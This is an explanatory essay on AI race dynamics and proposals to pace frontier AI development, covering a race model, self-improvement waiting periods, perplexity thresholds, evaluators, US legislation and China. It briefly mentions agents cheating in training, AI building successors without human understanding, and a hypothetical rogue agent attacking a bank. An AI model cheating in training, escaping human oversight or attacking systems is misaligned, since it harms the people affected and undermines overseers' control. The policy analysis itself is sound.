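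A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the rivalry between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a simple example, two teams have a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both start with full safety and an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, which is worth 0.01 under full rivalry (*e* = 1). The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss for either team, so both keep cutting until safety (*s*) falls to 0.5. Winning is then worth half as much, so a further cut would gain only 0.005, no more than the expected loss. The chance of disaster has risen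 from zero to 50 per cent, although neither team wanted a disaster. If the rivalry is half as strong (*e* = 0.5), even the first cut gains only 0.005, so both teams stay perfectly safe.

The result changes if the teams know each other's progress. Suppose both know that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the other team's is 0.6. With full rivalry, the second team would drop nearly every precaution to win, so the leader can't stay ahead with a safety level above 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With half the rivalry, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The second team would have to cut its own to 0.2 to overtake, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because a rival's AI with a safety level of 0.4 is already worth 0.2 to it.

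The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the two teams might have, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Full rivalry | Half the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about capability, including their own. But once each team knows its own capability, learning the other's can reduce the danger if the rivalry is moderate, because a team that is well ahead can be careful without losing the race. Adding more teams usually increases the danger. With five teams, full rivalry and no knowledge of capability, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

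Today's companies break several of the model's assumptions, so these percentages are not forecasts for them. The model has a single finish, but companies release new models every few months. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, whereas a careless developer in fifth place could also cause a real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of this "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. Other differences make the real race safer. Precautions don't always slow a company down, since customers also want agents that follow instructions, and governments can punish carelessness. The model also assumes that teams know how much risk each shortcut adds, while real executives disagree about whether the danger is zero or close to 50%.

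People seem to take more risks when they fear losing a race, at least in a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to the player's own risk, which could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers attributed unsafe choices to fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum, and not to a taste for risk alone. Players bore all the risk they took, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, so companies may have even less reason for caution.

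Supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, makes the opponent more likely to race, and may win a smaller prize than expected. If they are right, a better understanding of the danger could slow the race without enforcement, though it would not restrain an executive who thinks there is no danger.

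Anthropic responded to competition in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026), the company had hoped the pledge would start a "race to the top", in which rivals copied good safeguards, but suggested that this had not happened. By November Amodei sounded more hopeful. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Recruiting may well spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to make a company give up months of progress.

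### The proposals of 30 November

A law that bound every developer would let each one take precautions without falling behind. On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for such a law and described what Anthropic was already doing.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before companies train, use or release frontier models | Assessments before more powerful training runs |
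| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block unsafe models | Tests before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Work with evaluators has begun |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build later ones | A trial wait of 14 days, with safety work exempt |
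| Pacing the frontier | Power to block training or use above set thresholds unless safeguards have improved too | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks |

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one.

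The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI's intelligence relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at whether people can still monitor the models.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

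Häggström finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI will become unstoppable after six more generations, so the waits would add 84 days in total (6 × 14). By the same arithmetic, the law Amodei wants would add about 12 to 18 months.

Even these totals may be too high, because researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. If the new model would make them twice as fast, a 14-day wait sets them back only 7 days, and if it would make them ten times as fast, nearly 13 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI would otherwise speed it up most, which is when Amodei's control rod is most useful.

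A fixed wait also limits how many generations of AI can be built in a year. If AI could build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would still allow about 24 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic's trial would do little to slow this, but the proposed law could slow it a great deal. Companies might still make each generation a larger advance. Common Dreams quoted Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who called even the longer waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

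The Reuters article *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, published by Global News, attributed the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to investor pressure on AI companies. Competition from Anthropic's rivals is another likely reason. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, but if every company waited, their order would stay much the same. A law requiring them all to wait would remove that obstacle, though someone would still have to check that they complied.

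Compliance with a law that slowed the pace would be difficult to check. Anthropic's 14-day period begins when training ends, so under a similar law a company could use an almost finished model for research before then. It could also deny that a new model was capable enough for the law to apply. Inspectors would need records of which models researchers used and for what.

They would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, grew partly out of work on safety. Using a model to find out why agents cheat in training may also help a company train better agents. An exemption that covered such work could let much capabilities research continue, labelled as safety research, while one that excluded it would delay the research that the wait was meant to help.

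### Perplexity as a speedometer

Altman and Brockman think perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for shared thresholds. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that might come next, and perplexity measures how well it predicts the actual next token. As HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains, a model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, so a perfect score would be 0.

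In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gave log-perplexities on OpenAI's own program code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, and the third model 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

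Perplexity has a practical advantage over most tests of ability because a company can measure it during pretraining. A perplexity limit could therefore stop a run before anyone knew what the finished model could do. The limit would also still work if research were automated, because perplexity measures the result rather than how many people did the work.

Its main weakness is that it misses progress after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason in writing makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

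Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Anthropic had published no scores, and Zvi thought securities rules might prevent it from doing so until mid-December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether rivals and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a shared cap.

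A cap would also give companies a reason to score badly. For example, a company close to the limit could leave some program code out of its training data so that its model looked weaker on OpenAI's test than it was. Evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing the test text themselves and keeping it secret.

Published scores would ease Altman and Brockman's complaint that they make safety decisions without knowing what other companies are doing. But a company that saw it was slightly behind could be tempted to neglect safety, as in the race model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had set no first limit or date. Perplexity also compares models only with one another, so Altman and Brockman's other principle, that AI should not become too intelligent relative to people, still needs a measure.

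### What Anthropic's delay held back

Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, which postponed the next model it could use to build new products. The six-week delay is about a third of the time the best models' time horizons have recently taken to double. According to The Straits Times, the company also delayed full internal use of another frontier model.

Much of Anthropic's other work continued, including the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Dianne Penn, who manages products for its research division, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing", Freedom Bunker reported. Anthropic announced nothing that prevented its researchers from designing the next model or training existing ones further. If they used the chips set aside for pretraining to do this, the company lost less than six weeks of progress to the delay.

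Anthropic's change in staffing may matter more than the dates, because it makes the extra time more likely to go to safety. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The delay is also some evidence that a leading company can wait several weeks without an agreement, but it doesn't show that one could wait several months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Zvi, Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so they can hardly treat the delay as a lasting policy.

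### Checking promises and making them together

Embedded evaluators could find out whether a company was keeping such promises. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it trained and protected its models as it claimed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right" and did not set out a policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out.

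Outside evaluators have had less access than originally promised. Zvi writes that the companies are doing good things by letting evaluators in but aren't giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Without outside evaluators, the public depends on the companies' own reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the risk reports Anthropic now publishes on its models but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier developer to give evaluators access, so a company couldn't gain by refusing.

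Evaluators who find a problem still need someone with the power to act. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that under another proposed framework, the government evaluator could not block a model, and developers could release one if the evaluator missed its deadline. The test would therefore bind developers only if the agency had the staff and tools to finish on time. Amodei's version adds the power to block a model but doesn't supply the staff. Common Dreams reported a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so officially clearing a model could give dangerous development "a stamp of approval".

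Companies could try to agree on a pace without waiting for a law, but competition law makes this difficult. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers may end up with less choice and higher prices. An agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel even if its purpose were safety. The Indian Express reported that Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can publish its own perplexity score without an agreement, but agreeing on a common limit would be legally riskier. A waiting period required by law would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

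The White House accord of 29 September doesn't go that far. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The accord makes it easier for companies to discuss common standards, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under it. But it can't stop one company from moving faster than the others. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reported.

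### Trump and Congress

Trump supported auditors but not a slowdown. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Under the race model, one possible answer is that a company unable to slow down alone may welcome a rule that also slows its rivals.

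The November elections made an AI law more likely, but passing one would still not be easy. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks narrower measures, including rules against the theft of models and stronger export controls, could win such majorities. These measures would not require a slowdown, but they would make one safer for America.

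Pacing is meant to slow AI development before danger is imminent, and some existing bills would let the government intervene too late for that. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reported that a draft Anthropic promoted in October would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

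Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that this draft, the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. He proposed that someone write a bill based on the essay and see whether Anthropic backs it. That is a fair test, since Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

### China

An American law would bind only American developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if America paused and China didn't, the danger might instead come from Chinese models, which would eventually overtake American ones. The two main remedies it describes are holding back China's development and making a deal with China. Amodei wants both. According to InfoCom, he would stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. American companies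 could then work more carefully without losing their lead.

That lead may be smaller than the eight to ten months Ben Buchanan estimated. Freedom Bunker reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points on one index of GPT-6 Astra, which was then two months old. But a single index is weak evidence, and American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

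Export controls also don't stop China from stealing American models. 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing their weights, the numbers that make the models work. That is a good reason for Anthropic to spend part of its delay protecting its own weights.

Chinese developers have not slowed. Freedom Bunker reported that they had published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. A waiting period could not bind everyone who downloads such a model, and nobody can recall the model if evaluators later find it dangerous.

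China has agreed to talk with the United States about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). If a rogue AI agent attacked a Chinese bank, the channel could help Washington explain that it had not ordered the attack, but the channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

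The subtitle of LawAI's article, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests a possible bargain in which America eases its restrictions if China agrees to slow down. This would give Beijing a reason to accept limits it might otherwise see as an attempt to keep China behind. Each country would still need a way to check that the other had slowed, and America could not easily take back chips it had already sold.
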